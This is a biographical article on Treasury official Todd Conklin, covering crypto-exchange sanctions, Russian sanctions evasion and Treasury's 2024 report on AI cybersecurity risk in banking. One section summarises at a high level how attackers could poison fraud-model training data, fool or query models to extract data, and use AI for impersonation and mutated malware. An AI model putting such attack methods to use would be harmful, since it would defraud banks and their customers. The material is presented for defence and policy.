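# Todd Conklin, US Treasury cybersecurity official and Chief AI Officer

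## From sanctions investigator to Treasury's cyber adviser, up to 2023

Todd Conklin is an American civil servant who made his career at the US Treasury Department, moving from sanctions investigations to data systems and then to cybersecurity. In 2024 he became the department's Chief AI Officer, responsible for coordinating its own use of AI and managing the risks. He took that post while heading the Treasury office that works with banks on cyber risk, so he dealt with AI both inside the department and in the wider financial system. He is not the Todd Conklin who writes about workplace safety.

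Most of Conklin's early work was for the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions. OFAC mainly does this through designation, which means adding a person or company to the sanctions list. Designation blocks their US assets and bars Americans from dealing with them. OFAC is part of the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence (TFI), the branch of Treasury that handles sanctions and illicit finance. Conklin later headed the Office of Cybersecurity and Critical Infrastructure Protection (OCCIP), which works with financial firms and their regulators on cyber risk. According to a U.S. Treasury job notice, the head of OCCIP is the senior American on the Group of 7's Cyber Expert Group and works with international standard-setters such as the Financial Stability Board.

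### Early posts and the data work

Before joining Treasury, Conklin was an intelligence officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite imagery, and an investigator at the Secret Service, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal officials. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, lists the same two agencies. The speaker biography in *TRM Talks Russia Sanctions*, TRM Labs' notice for a March 2022 webinar, adds various positions at Exxon Mobil. None of the three sources dates these jobs, and no biography gives his education.

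Conklin was OFAC's liaison to Afghanistan's National Interdiction Unit, a counter-narcotics police unit, from 2010 to 2011, and then OFAC's attaché to Mexico and Central America until 2013. He rose to deputy associate director in the office that picks sanctions targets. He then became TFI's chief data officer, and later its chief information officer for "intelligence platforms and innovation".

The fullest description of the systems he worked on comes from a speaker page of the ASU+GSV Summit, an education and technology conference. He "worked to develop" a hybrid cloud, which combines rented computing services with the department's own machines, and a central platform for Treasury's sanctions and anti-money-laundering data. Such a platform lets an analyst looking into a target search both sets of data in one place. He also set up and chaired a board to govern TFI's data. The page doesn't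 specify how far the cloud or the platform had come when he moved on.

The biographies disagree about when Conklin joined Treasury. TRM Labs and the ASU+GSV Summit both say he joined OFAC in 2007, while ExecutiveGov says he joined Treasury in September 2010 as the liaison in Afghanistan. ExecutiveGov also says he had spent "over 16 years" in the federal government by the time of his 2024 appointment, which would fit a government career that began around 2007 and reached Treasury three years later. It would fit other sequences too, and the conflict can't be resolved without dates for his work at the Secret Service and the geospatial agency.

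Sources differ on his title just before 2024. ExecutiveGov and the ASU+GSV Summit list him as deputy assistant secretary for OCCIP, while MeriTalk lists him as deputy assistant secretary for "cyber threat intelligence".

By October 2021 he was also counselor to Wally Adeyemo, the deputy secretary and Treasury's second-ranking official. In that role he led the department's cybersecurity work, and in March 2022 he was still chief information officer as well. His first public statements date from this period and concern ransomware.

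### SUEX and the counter-ransomware strategy

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them, nearly always in cryptocurrency. American officials put ransomware payments in 2020 at over $400 million, more than four times the 2019 level, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Robust Actions to Counter Ransomware* (2021). To turn the ransom into ordinary money without attracting notice, a gang needs an exchange that asks few questions. Treasury planned to go after these exchanges so that gangs couldn't cash out and would no longer profit from attacks.

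The first target was SUEX, a service registered in the Czech Republic that did business from Russia. OFAC designated it on 21 September 2021, the first time the office had sanctioned a cryptocurrency exchange. Treasury said SUEX had handled proceeds from at least eight types of ransomware and that over 40% of its known transaction history involved illicit actors.

The designation blocked any SUEX property within US jurisdiction and barred Americans from dealing with the company. Foreign banks and exchanges that kept serving it risked sanctions themselves. *Treasury Takes Aim at Ransomware and Illicit Cryptocurrency Trading* (2021), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, predicted that international banks would drop SUEX for this reason. The threat mattered more than usual because SUEX was a "nested" exchange, one that ran its customers' trades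 through accounts at larger exchanges, and those exchanges had a lot to lose.

Treasury combined the sanctions with advice. On the same day, OFAC strongly discouraged victims from paying ransoms and said those who reported an attack and cooperated could expect lenient treatment if the money turned out to have gone to a sanctioned party. In October it published compliance guidance for the cryptocurrency industry, which advised firms to block users whose internet addresses were in sanctioned countries, screen transactions against listed wallets, and recheck old transactions whenever OFAC listed a new wallet.

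Conklin presented that guidance in an interview with TRM Labs, which sells cryptocurrency-tracing software and so had a commercial interest in the advice. He was cautious about what sanctions could do. He said in *Watch the Interview* that Treasury saw ransomware as fundamentally a cybersecurity problem, and that "just attacking the crypto ecosystem is not going to fix the core problem", which was weak security across many sectors.

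Conklin's own share of this work is hard to establish. The ASU+GSV Summit page says he "designed and implemented" the counter-ransomware strategy, but conference biographies usually come from the speaker or the speaker's office. Treasury's announcement of the SUEX action does not name him, and it was Adeyemo who briefed reporters (Mehrotra and Jacobs, 2021, *U.S. Treasury sanctions crypto exchange Suex over ransomware transactions*).

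Six months later, in the conversation summarised in TRM Labs' *5 Key Takeaways on Russia Sanctions*, Conklin said SUEX had moved $1.6 billion in the year and a half before its designation. He said it moved $13,000 in the month of the designation and nothing after that.

The monthly average of about $89 million had fallen to the price of a used car. OFAC announced the sanctions on 21 September, and the published summary doesn't make clear whether Conklin meant that calendar month or the month after the announcement. If he meant the month after, the figures support him. If he meant September, two thirds of it had passed before the announcement, so SUEX must have been almost idle already and the sanctions can't explain the collapse.

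The $1.6 billion is also well above the other public count. CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Chainalysis, a competitor of TRM Labs, found about $481 million in bitcoin at SUEX's deposit addresses, including nearly $162 million from ransomware gangs, scammers, darknet markets and high-risk exchanges. The figures may differ because Chainalysis counted bitcoin deposits and Conklin counted everything SUEX moved, but the summary gives no source for his figure. His total includes lawful business, so it is not a measure of ransom money.

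More important, these figures cover only one exchange, and the money could move through others. In November 2021 OFAC designated Chatex, which had been using SUEX for its own transactions. Treasury traced over half of Chatex's known transactions to illicit or high-risk activity.

Reported ransomware payments did not fall either. Financial firms must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN, Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and those linked to ransomware came to $590 million in the first half of 2021. *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Wally Adeyemo* (Adeyemo, 2022) puts the total for the whole year at nearly $1.2 billion. That leaves roughly $600 million for the second half, when OFAC sanctioned SUEX and Chatex. It would be unfair to call this a failure, since reports can lag behind payments and Treasury was urging firms to report more, but the SUEX figures alone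 would have led a reader to expect a decline.

The crypto exchange Garantex opened in Estonia in 2019 but served mainly Russians, from an office tower in Moscow, according to The Insider's *U.S. adds crypto exchange co-founders to sanctions list over activities in Russia*. Estonia revoked its licence in February 2022 and OFAC designated it that April, but it kept operating for almost three more years. Losing Western partners hurt Garantex less than it had hurt SUEX, perhaps because customers could pay in rubles at its Moscow office.

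A police operation finally closed Garantex. On 7 March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its web domains and froze more than $26 million, and Tether, the company behind the largest dollar-linked token, blocked its wallets. Within days, Telegram channels tied to Garantex were promoting Grinex, an exchange with a nearly identical interface registered in Kyrgyzstan the previous December. Treasury said money from ransomware groups including Conti, Black Basta and LockBit had passed through Garantex (The Hacker News, 2025). OFAC put Garantex's dealings with ransomware gangs and other cybercriminals at more than $100 million since 2019, according to the law firm Willkie's *United States designates Garantex for enabling cybercriminals* (2025).

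OFAC designated Grinex in August 2025. A month later, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2025) reported that Transparency International's exiled Russian branch had found Garantex itself still moving clients' money through services on Telegram. Grinex suspended operations on 16 April 2026, after a theft of about $13.7 million that it blamed on Western intelligence agencies. ThaiCERT's *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026) reports that Chainalysis doubted that explanation because the thieves had not moved the money the way state hackers typically do.

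Conklin's caution in October 2021 has held up better than the figures he gave in March 2022. An exchange that depended on larger ones shut down around the time it was designated, but another with its own base in Moscow kept operating for three years after its designation.

### Could Russia run on cryptocurrency?

Conklin gave the SUEX numbers while discussing whether the Kremlin could use cryptocurrency to get around sanctions. Many people wondered about this after Russia invaded Ukraine in late February 2022 and Western governments cut much of Russia's financial system off from their own. Speaking on the TRM Labs webinar with Carole House of the White House National Security Council, Conklin said, "You can't flip a switch overnight and run a G20 economy on cryptocurrency".

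His reasons were that Russia's economy ran on ordinary state-issued money and that it had not built the systems through which buyers, sellers and banks would pay each other in cryptocurrency. If anything, the government had been reluctant to move toward cryptocurrency payments over the previous two years, while it built up conventional reserves.

To make payments in cryptocurrency, Russia's central bank would have needed a large existing stock or a way to buy one with its reserves. A purchase that large should have caused a surge in the market before the sanctions were imposed, and Treasury had seen none. Trading did increase afterwards, when Moscow banned the conversion of foreign currency, but Conklin attributed this largely to ordinary Russians looking for an alternative to the falling ruble.

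The last reason was liquidity. Too little cryptocurrency was for sale to cover a large economy's transactions, even if its central bank had been free to spend its reserves.

Conklin made an exception for individuals. A sanctioned oligarch needs to move far less money than a state does, and could turn to exchanges that ignore the rules. He thought even oligarchs would use cryptocurrency only as a secondary method. Wealthy Russians already used front companies, relatives acting as owners on paper, gold and foreign currency, so cryptocurrency "frankly isn't at the top of their list".

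Michael Mosier, a former acting director of FinCEN, quoted the line at a Senate Banking Committee hearing soon afterwards, attributing it to "my successor as counselor to the deputy secretary" without naming Conklin. Blockworks' *Impossible for Russia To Evade Sanctions With Crypto, FinCEN Rep Says* recorded some disagreement at the hearing. Michael Chobanian, who founded a Ukrainian exchange, thought it physically impossible to move sums of that size into cryptocurrency. Senator Elizabeth Warren was less reassured and announced a bill to let the president sanction foreign cryptocurrency firms that served sanctioned Russians.

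Senator Bob Menendez raised mining, in which computers use electricity to earn new bitcoin. Russia had 13.6% of the world's bitcoin mining at the time. This is a gap in Conklin's argument as he put it, since a country that mines coins doesn't have to buy them and so wouldn't cause a surge in the market. The gap is limited, though, because mining yields only a steady trickle of coins and doesn't supply the missing payment infrastructure.

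Elizabeth Rosenberg, Treasury's assistant secretary for terrorist financing and financial crimes, used the same image in a speech to the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association. The speech is undated but was apparently given in April 2022, since she said Garantex had been designated "earlier this month". In *Remarks by Assistant Secretary for Terrorist Financing and Financial Crimes Elizabeth Rosenberg*, she added her own reason, which was that a sanctioned country's suppliers might refuse to take cryptocurrency or might not want to be seen helping a pariah state. She also said Treasury had just acted against Russian mining companies. Her superior, Adeyemo (2022), still agreed in June, saying in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary of the Treasury Wally Adeyemo at Consensus 2022* that cryptocurrency had not so far been a major route around the sanctions.

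This looks right as a judgement about 2022. But Conklin's claim depended on the word "overnight", and Russians have since had years to build what he said they lacked. In late 2024 the state-linked bank PSB and Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan oligarch, created a payment network called A7. Its token, A7A5, is pegged to the ruble and backed by deposits at PSB. This eases the liquidity problem because the issuer can create tokens against rubles instead of finding bitcoin on the open market. About $9.3 billion in A7A5 moved through Grinex in four months, according to Transparency International Russia's *Crypto Laundromat*.

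By A7's own account, its payments had reached 7.5 trillion rubles ($89.5 billion) as of January 2026, equal to about 13% of Russia's foreign trade in 2025. The figure, reported in The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026), covers more than cryptocurrency. A7 relies heavily on companies in third countries that use false trade documents to pass off sanctioned payments as ordinary business. This closely resembles the methods Conklin described, though A7 also has a token and a state-linked bank among its founders. A7 serves both the state and the oligarchs, which Conklin had treated as separate cases.

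Western governments have responded by targeting whole networks rather than single exchanges, a shift that the Polish Institute of International Affairs dates to 2025 in *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*. There are signs that this is having an effect. In July 2026, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal reported in *Санкційна петля затягнулася* that trading in A7A5 had dropped by 96%. OFAC nonetheless took further action against the A7 network that October, designating it a significant transnational criminal organization.

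### The cloud report and the steering group

Conklin's cyber work also included defending banks, and on the webinar he had expressed concern about burnout among security staff after a series of serious software vulnerabilities. In February 2023 Treasury published a long study of a slower-moving risk, the financial sector's increasing use of computing and storage rented from a few large cloud companies.

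The U.S. Treasury's *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services* found that the cloud could make banks more resilient, and described six difficulties. It drew on work with the Financial and Banking Information Infrastructure Committee (FBIIC), a group of federal and state financial regulators. The study set no rules and took no position on whether banks should move to the cloud.

Some of these concerned the relationship between a bank and its cloud provider. Several banks wanted more information from providers about outages, subcontractors and security tests. Skilled staff were scarce, and many security incidents happened because customers had set up their cloud services incorrectly. Small banks had little bargaining power over contracts.

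Other difficulties affected the whole sector. A failure at one provider could disrupt many banks at once. Switching providers is hard, and no bank told Treasury that it could run its core operations on several public clouds simultaneously. Treasury could not say how dangerous this concentration was, because banks had no common way to measure which of their cloud uses were critical and no single regulator could see all of them. The sixth difficulty was that differing foreign rules could keep international banks from using one system everywhere.

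In May 2023, Treasury launched the steering group it had promised, the Cloud Executive Steering Group. Its five co-chairs came from government and the financial industry, according to the U.S. Treasury's *U.S. Department of the Treasury Kicks Off Public-Private Executive Steering Group* (2023). The three officials were Graham Steele of Treasury, acting Comptroller of the Currency Michael Hsu, and Rohit Chopra of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The other two were Bill Demchak, chief executive of the bank PNC, and Ron Green of Mastercard, who chaired the Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council (FSSCC), an industry-led body that coordinates infrastructure security among financial firms.

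The FSSCC led three of the group's six tasks: good practice in vetting cloud providers, a guide for banks planning a full or partial move to the cloud, and better monitoring of cloud services. Hsu's office was to produce a common vocabulary, and Chopra's bureau was to improve how regulators share information. Treasury took on the most sensitive question itself, whether existing law gives regulators enough power over the cloud companies. By July 2024, Treasury and the FSSCC had published documents from the project and planned others on incident response and concentration.

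Conklin's part in this work is unclear. Adeyemo is the official quoted in both Treasury announcements, the one above and the U.S. Treasury's *New Treasury Report Assesses Opportunities, Challenges Facing Financial Sector Cloud-Based Technology Adoption* (2023), and neither mentions Conklin. His biographies don't credit him with the study or the steering group, and none says when he became head of OCCIP, so it is unclear whether he was running that office when the study came out. He returned to the subject of small banks and the cloud in public remarks in 2024.

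## Chief AI Officer and the Treasury report of March 2024

Conklin announced on LinkedIn in January 2024 that he was becoming Treasury's Chief AI Officer and deputy assistant secretary for cyber. MeriTalk's *Treasury Taps Todd Conklin for Chief AI Cyber Posts* described the AI role as helping to adopt AI across the department and overseeing good practice. The description was vague, and the White House didn't issue detailed instructions for the role until two months later.

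President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued on 30 October 2023, required federal agencies to name a Chief AI Officer and described the role in broad terms. White House budget director Shalanda Young (2024) set out the details on 28 March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known by its number, M-24-10. The memorandum gave agencies 60 days to make the appointment. Agencies that already had an officer, as Treasury did, had to consider whether that person needed more authority.

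### What the job required

M-24-10 covered only agencies' own use of AI, so the new title gave Conklin no power over banks.

He had to work through a Treasury governance board of senior officials that met at least twice a year. The memorandum required the deputy secretary to chair the board and the Chief AI Officer to serve as vice-chair. Treasury's deputy secretary was Adeyemo, whom Conklin already advised on cybersecurity.

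The officer also had to keep an inventory of the agency's AI uses, update it at least once a year and publish a version of it. From 2024 the inventory had to identify any use that affected people's safety or rights, such as helping decide who receives a government benefit. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum safeguards to those systems or stop using them. Under the memorandum, certain kinds of AI belonged in this category by default, but the Chief AI Officer could rule that a particular system did not. That required a written risk assessment and a report to the budget office within 30 days, and the officer could not delegate the decision. The officer could also waive individual safeguards. These were probably the strongest powers in the job, since they determined which systems were exempt from the rules.

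Each agency then had until late September 2024 to publish a plan for complying with the memorandum. Treasury met the deadline, according to *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of how agencies carried out the new requirements. Treasury's plan included separate training for general users, technical experts, purchasing staff and leaders. In the plan, the department also complained that federal guidance on what counts as AI kept changing. It was still writing its policy on acceptable use.

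It is unconfirmed whether Conklin prepared that plan. Young made the Chief AI Officer responsible for preparing it, but Wang and colleagues quote it without saying who did. The following year's plan, *U.S. Department of the Treasury Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), names Paras Malik, who was Chief AI Officer by then, as its preparer.

Conklin did this alongside his cyber work. His ASU+GSV Summit speaker page lists him as Chief AI Officer, head of OCCIP and counselor to the deputy secretary for cyber. It was normal for Chief AI Officers to hold more than one post. Wang and colleagues found the names of 80 across 266 agencies, and 71 of them (89%) held another post. Some officers told the researchers that this was practical, given short deadlines and little money. Officers at larger agencies saw the case for a full-time role, partly because questions from Congress, oversight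 bodies and the press took up so much time.

Young had allowed agencies to choose an existing official only if that person had "significant expertise in AI". Conklin's biographies show long experience with data and cybersecurity but no earlier job devoted to AI. Many of his counterparts had not held one either. They usually also served as chief information officer or chief data officer, running their agency's own systems, whereas Conklin's other post was in OCCIP, which worked with the banks.

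### How Treasury wrote the 2024 AI report

Executive Order 14110 also gave Treasury 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions should manage AI-specific cybersecurity risks. Treasury published *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* on 27 March 2024, a day before both the deadline and the release of M-24-10.

OCCIP led the work on the report, according to the press release from the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024). Conklin, who was running that office, discussed the findings on the day of publication in TRM Labs' *US Treasury Focuses on AI Challenges and Opportunities with Todd Conklin* (2024). The report is the department's, and there is no way to tell which parts he wrote or shaped. The press release quotes Nellie Liang, the under secretary for domestic finance, and does not mention Conklin.

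One passage in the report concerns Conklin's former job as TFI's chief data officer. Some financial institutions told Treasury that they were mapping their data under one lead official, and Treasury gave that post as an example within the department. The chief data officer's office had led several years of work on CACHE, a shared data platform launched in 2023. This appears to be the platform in Conklin's biography, although he had left the post before the launch.

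The report was based mainly on 42 interviews from late 2023, which Treasury arranged with help from the FSSCC and private-sector members of the cloud steering group. The participants included most of the best-known American banks, along with Microsoft, Google Cloud, Nvidia and several security companies. Only five were small banks or credit unions, and none was a consumer group. FinCEN, which is part of Treasury, also took part.

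Interviews like these can show what firms said they were doing and what worried them, but not how often criminals use AI against banks or how well the banks' defences work. Five small institutions also can't represent the thousands that Treasury didn't interview. Treasury acknowledged that its observations reflected participants' perceptions and were not "an authoritative assessment of actual AI usage or terminology". Most findings refer to "many" or "some" firms without a count. The participants also disagreed about what "artificial intelligence" meant, so two banks that both reported using it may have meant quite different systems.

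Many participants had a stake in the result. IBM (2024) told customers that its cloud team had engaged with Treasury so that the concerns of its Financial Services Cloud Council would be "heard and incorporated". Treasury cited IBM research in which companies using AI and automation for security reported lower costs from data breaches, and IBM sells such tools. Such contact is ordinary, but it weakens the evidence wherever the participants shared an interest. For example, all of them told Treasury that existing financial rules allowed "prudent innovation".

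### What attackers could do with AI

Treasury listed four ways criminals could use AI. The first was social engineering, which means deceiving a person instead of breaking into a machine. A language model can write a convincing message for a particular target, sometimes drawing on the target's social media posts. AI can also produce malicious code, including slightly altered versions of known malware that slip past security software looking for an exact match. Tools that help developers find weaknesses in their own systems can help intruders find the same weaknesses. Finally, criminals could spread disinformation during an attack to make it more effective.

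The evidence was much stronger for deception than for the other threats. In one early case, fraudsters reportedly imitated a chief executive's voice and took nearly $250,000 from a British subsidiary. In 2024 an employee in Hong Kong reportedly transferred $25 million to people posing as the company's chief financial officer. Most of the financial institutions said that successful attacks so far had mainly involved social engineering and false identities. Treasury's discussion of malicious code and the discovery of weaknesses was largely a forecast.

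Banks' own AI systems could also become targets. An attacker might corrupt the data a model learns from, so that a fraud detector classifies certain fraudulent payments as normal. Someone with access to a finished model can design inputs that fool it, query it to extract confidential data, or, with enough queries, build a working copy. AI is more exposed to such attacks than ordinary software because its behaviour depends on the data used to train and test it. Treasury therefore advised banks to protect training and test data as carefully as the data in their live systems. Only a few of the institutions it interviewed had begun to study these attacks.

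Treasury expected attackers to have the advantage at first. If AI shortens the time needed to find a weakness and write code to exploit it, an intruder can attack before the bank has installed a fix. Banks also appeared to be adopting generative AI slowly, and Treasury thought this was because some doubted that their existing risk management was adequate for it.

Yet many interviewees thought banks could manage most of the risk as they manage other IT risks. Both views can be right if AI mainly makes familiar attacks faster and cheaper, because the old defences still apply but banks have less time to use them. Impersonation is harder to explain this way. Treasury warned that even a live video call with a known client might no longer prove who the client was. A bank would then need a different check, such as a digital token that the customer holds, because doing the same check faster wouldn't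 help.

### The fraud data gap

The report's most distinctive finding was that small banks have less data than large ones for building fraud detection models. These models learn from past cases, and their accuracy depends on the number and variety of those cases and on how well the bank recorded them. Large banks have more past cases because they have more customers. The small institutions Treasury interviewed said they had too little data to build their own models, even if they could overcome their other shortages.

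One firm had about 400 people working on AI to prevent fraud, while smaller firms said they lacked the staff and equipment to develop any models. Some also had trouble getting their own data from their core providers, the companies that supply the software a bank uses to run its accounts and payments.

A small bank can have very few examples of each type of fraud to learn from. Suppose, hypothetically, that one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. A large bank that handles 2 billion payments a year would then have 200,000 cases, and a small bank that handles 2 million would have 200. If the fraud divides evenly into ten types, the large bank would have 20,000 examples of each and the small bank would have 20.

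The small bank must also set aside some cases to test its model. If it sets aside a quarter, it trains on 15 examples of each type and tests on five. Missing one of the five lowers the measured detection rate from 100% to 80%, so the bank can hardly tell a good model from a mediocre one. At the large bank, which tests on 5,000, one miss changes the rate by 0.02 percentage points.

In the same example, 1,000 small banks would have as many cases as the large bank if they pooled their records. Financial firms have exchanged information about cyber threats through an industry centre since 1999, but Treasury found no clearinghouse through which institutions of all sizes could quickly share fraud data. The American Bankers Association was developing an exchange, and the Bank Policy Institute, another industry group, was also working on the problem. Treasury suggested that the government could add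 its records of past fraud to a common pool.

Pooling data has drawbacks, which Treasury mentioned only briefly. It spreads sensitive transaction histories more widely, and the old records may over-represent some groups among fraud cases.

A small bank can also buy a model that a supplier has trained on data from many banks, so a lack of in-house data doesn't necessarily mean worse protection. The bank has less control over a bought model and less insight into how it works, but Treasury gave no figures on whether such models catch less fraud.

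Treasury also argued that large banks' success in preventing fraud could hurt small banks. One large firm estimated that models trained entirely on its own historical data had cut fraud by 50%. Treasury inferred that the fraud these models blocked would "likely shift to more vulnerable corners of the sector", such as smaller institutions. Several interviewees feared that small banks would eventually lose out to larger ones as a result.

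This is an inference, and Treasury gave no measurements to support it. The 50% figure is one unnamed firm's estimate, with no baseline or time period. The report has no figures showing that fraud rose at small banks as it fell at large ones, which a test of the claim would need.

The inference is more plausible for some frauds than for others. A criminal who has stolen the login of a large bank's customer can't use it at a small bank, but someone opening accounts under an invented identity can choose any bank and has good reason to choose the one with the weakest checks. Blocked criminals might also give up or turn to other crimes. Some displacement seems likely, but the report gives no basis for estimating how much.

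### Ten next steps and the omissions

The report ended with ten next steps, two of them for small institutions. To narrow the gap in AI capability, Treasury would bring core providers together with the industry and regulators, and look for ways to give small banks access to AI tools. To narrow the fraud data gap, it would work with the American Bankers Association and others, and share more of its own data. As part of this work, the Chief AI Officer would assemble an anti-fraud "surge team" from across the department, the only specific task the report gave him. Treasury had some experience in this area, as its payments bureau had recovered over $375 million in fiscal year 2023 with a process that used AI.

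Treasury also planned to map the regulations that applied to AI in cybersecurity and fraud, since some banks feared conflicting demands from state and federal regulators. It would continue talks with foreign governments, help adapt a federal framework for managing AI risk to the financial sector, and work on a common set of AI terms.

The remaining four were about the technology and the people using it. Treasury would consider "nutrition labels" that disclose what data went into an AI system, study how to explain the outputs of opaque models, and keep following new forms of digital identification. Treasury recommended training to address the shortage of skilled staff but promised no action of its own. Most of the promises were to study, discuss or monitor something, and Treasury set itself no deadlines.

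The report left out consumer and investor protection, financial stability, and disparate impact, which is when an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than others. It also took no position on whether new laws or regulations were necessary. A narrow scope was reasonable because the order had asked for a report on cybersecurity, but Treasury chose to cover fraud as well, where the omissions matter more. A fraud model can block an honest customer's payment, and Treasury called for better fraud detection without examining how often that happens or which customers it affects.

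### The industry's response and the end of the order

Trade publications emphasized different parts of the report. ABA Banking Journal, published by the American Bankers Association, led with the advice to strengthen risk management and share information about threats. National Mortgage News' *Treasury report examines gaps in banks' AI risk management* stressed the divide between large and small banks, as well as weaknesses in how banks handled AI risk.

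The industry's fullest statement was an FSSCC paper of February 2024, which Treasury printed as an annex to its report. The FSSCC said AI had transformed fraud detection but gave no figures. It warned that uncertainty about regulation could delay useful tools even at banks with good controls, and asked regulators to judge a firm's overall approach to risk. It also acknowledged that human review of AI output, a common safeguard, has limits because reviewers differ in experience and some may come to trust the output too much.

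President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The budget office replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21 that April, but Treasury kept its internal structure. Malik's plan of September 2025 refers to an AI governance board and lists him as Chief AI Officer.

The revocation changed little for banks because the 2024 AI report had imposed no requirements on them. Treasury had also met its obligation under the order by publishing the report. The ten next steps were Treasury's own promises, which new leaders could keep or drop. Under Secretary Scott Bessent, Treasury continued to work with the FSSCC on AI and cybersecurity.

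## What Conklin said about AI in banking, and Treasury after him

Conklin spent the months after the 2024 AI report explaining it to reporters, bankers and security specialists. He began on 27 March, the day it came out, with a half-hour podcast for TRM Labs. The TRM Labs summary lists its subjects as current uses of AI, threats and good practice, but doesn't quote him. His earliest quoted remarks are from April and, like most of his later ones, are about small banks.

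### The April briefing

The American Bankers Association held an online press briefing that month with Conklin and two leaders of the FSSCC. Conklin said that large institutions had been using AI against fraud and cyberattacks for a decade, and that he had seen a "significant reduction" in fraud at some of the largest. Small banks still had "growth to do", according to CyberScoop's *Treasury official*.

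He put no number on the reduction, so his remark adds little to the single firm's estimate in the 2024 AI report.

He also said the industry had done "very well" at narrowing the cybersecurity gap between large and small banks. He was therefore mainly worried about fraud, where small banks lack the large banks' records of past cases.

Conklin wanted small institutions to have "the same advantage from a defensive perspective" as the largest ones, by using what those had already built. Paul Benda, the FSSCC's vice chair and an executive at the bankers' association, suggested giving small banks more data and better training systems, and sharing what large banks had learned in "sandboxes", closed environments for trying out new tools.

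Neither man explained why a large bank would share a system it had paid to build. It has some reason to, since thieves can send money stolen from its customers to accounts at poorly defended banks. But low fraud losses are also a competitive advantage, which gives it a reason not to share.

Conklin said core providers had "a significant role to play" in closing the gap, and Treasury and the FSSCC had brought several of them into their discussions. A provider that serves hundreds of banks can add a fraud model to the software those banks already run, so none of them has to hire its own specialists. If contracts and privacy law allow it, the provider can also train the model on records from all its clients. But small banks would then depend even more on these companies, and some had told Treasury they already struggled to get their own data back from their providers.

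### Nutrition labels for AI

Some of the banks Treasury interviewed had suggested a label for generative AI products, based on the nutrition labels on food. The vendor would state what data it had used to train the model, where the data came from, and how the model would incorporate anything a bank submitted. A bank could then check, for example, whether customer details that its staff typed into a chatbot might become training data.

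At the April briefing Conklin said labels would be "really significant" for small institutions, which rely on outside data sources and would have to show regulators that they could explain their AI. Debbie Guild, who chaired the FSSCC and ran technology and security at PNC, said labels wouldn't "be something that everybody will care about", though she saw value in knowing when a model "stopped being trained". That date matters for fraud, because a model whose training ended in January has no examples of a scam that first appeared in March.

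These views are compatible. A bank of PNC's size can question a vendor at length and test the product itself. A small bank often has to take what the vendor offers and may learn little about the product beyond what is on the label, so Conklin was probably right about who would benefit most.

He seems to have expected labels to help more with explainability than they can, though. U.S. Treasury's *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, issued that June, called a model explainable if people can understand what it produces and decides, or can follow how it relates its inputs to one another. A bank can't learn from a list of training data why the model blocked a particular customer's payment. It needs a model that can output reasons for its decisions, or a separate method of working them out.

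It is also unclear which regulator Conklin meant. CyberScoop quoted him as saying that the "Regulatory Oversight Committee" would require explainability. Outside the quotation, the reporter identified this as an international body of more than 65 regulators and other public officials. A committee of that name and size exists, but it deals with identification codes and data standards for financial transactions and does not supervise small American banks. Conklin may have meant the banks' own supervisors, or regulatory oversight in general, so the remark is not good evidence that an international rule was coming.

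### Speaking to bankers and security specialists

On 11 June 2024 Conklin spoke on a panel at the American Bankers Association's risk and compliance conference in Seattle. He urged banks of all sizes to answer Treasury's request for information and said their answers would inform future policy and guidance, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Department AI chief encourages bank feedback on the technology* (2024). He particularly wanted to hear from "our smallest institutions". Those that didn't want to submit a response could instead join a project on AI-related fraud and cyber threats run by the association and the FSSCC.

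The appeal addressed a real weakness in the March report, for which Treasury had interviewed only five small banks and credit unions.

Conklin also pointed the audience to two recommendations in that report. A bank should have one person or group able to drive AI work across the whole organisation, much as the White House had just required of federal agencies. It should also question vendors closely about their AI, and the report had several pages on what to ask. The second recommendation is probably more useful to a small bank, which buys most of its AI and may have few projects to coordinate.

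The next day the McCrary Institute, a cybersecurity research centre at Auburn University, released an interview with him on its podcast *Cyber Focus*. He discussed the job of a Chief AI Officer, the difficulties small institutions have with cloud and AI, and Project Fortress, a Treasury programme for proactive cyber defence. The institute's episode notes, *Treasury's Cyber Defenses and AI Future with Todd Conklin* (2024), quote him on the need to "automate the flow of intelligence" from the government to the people defending financial firms. This fits the March report's warning that AI could leave banks less time to react.

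He also mentioned an incident at a "small entity" that had "an outsized impact". The notes don't name the firm or describe the incident, but the remark suggests another reason to protect small firms, since larger ones may depend on their services.

In the same interview Conklin described a "Treasury model" in which the financial industry helps the department choose its priorities. Firms know their own systems best, but the priorities then depend on which firms take part, and a bank with only a few technical staff can rarely spare one for a committee in Washington.

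In July he discussed the cloud again, saying that vendors had "forced" small banks into it. The 2023 cloud report had found that these banks had little bargaining power over contracts. When a core provider moves its software to the cloud, a client bank has to move too or find another provider. AI can reach a small bank the same way, as a new feature in software it already uses, before anyone there has decided to adopt it. This makes his advice about vendors more urgent than his advice about appointing an AI lead.

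All these remarks concern fraud, cyberattacks, dependence on suppliers and unequal defences. In the published quotations and summaries, he does not discuss human extinction or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. He was speaking about banks to people who work with them, so this omission does not indicate what he thinks about those risks.

### What Treasury heard back

Treasury received 103 letters in response to its request and published a summary, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, in December 2024. Jensen and Laxton (2024), the lead authors, worked in the Office of Financial Institutions, which had also handled the request. Conklin's office, OCCIP, was one of several that collaborated. In Seattle he had been promoting a project led by another part of Treasury, so its conclusions can't be treated as his.

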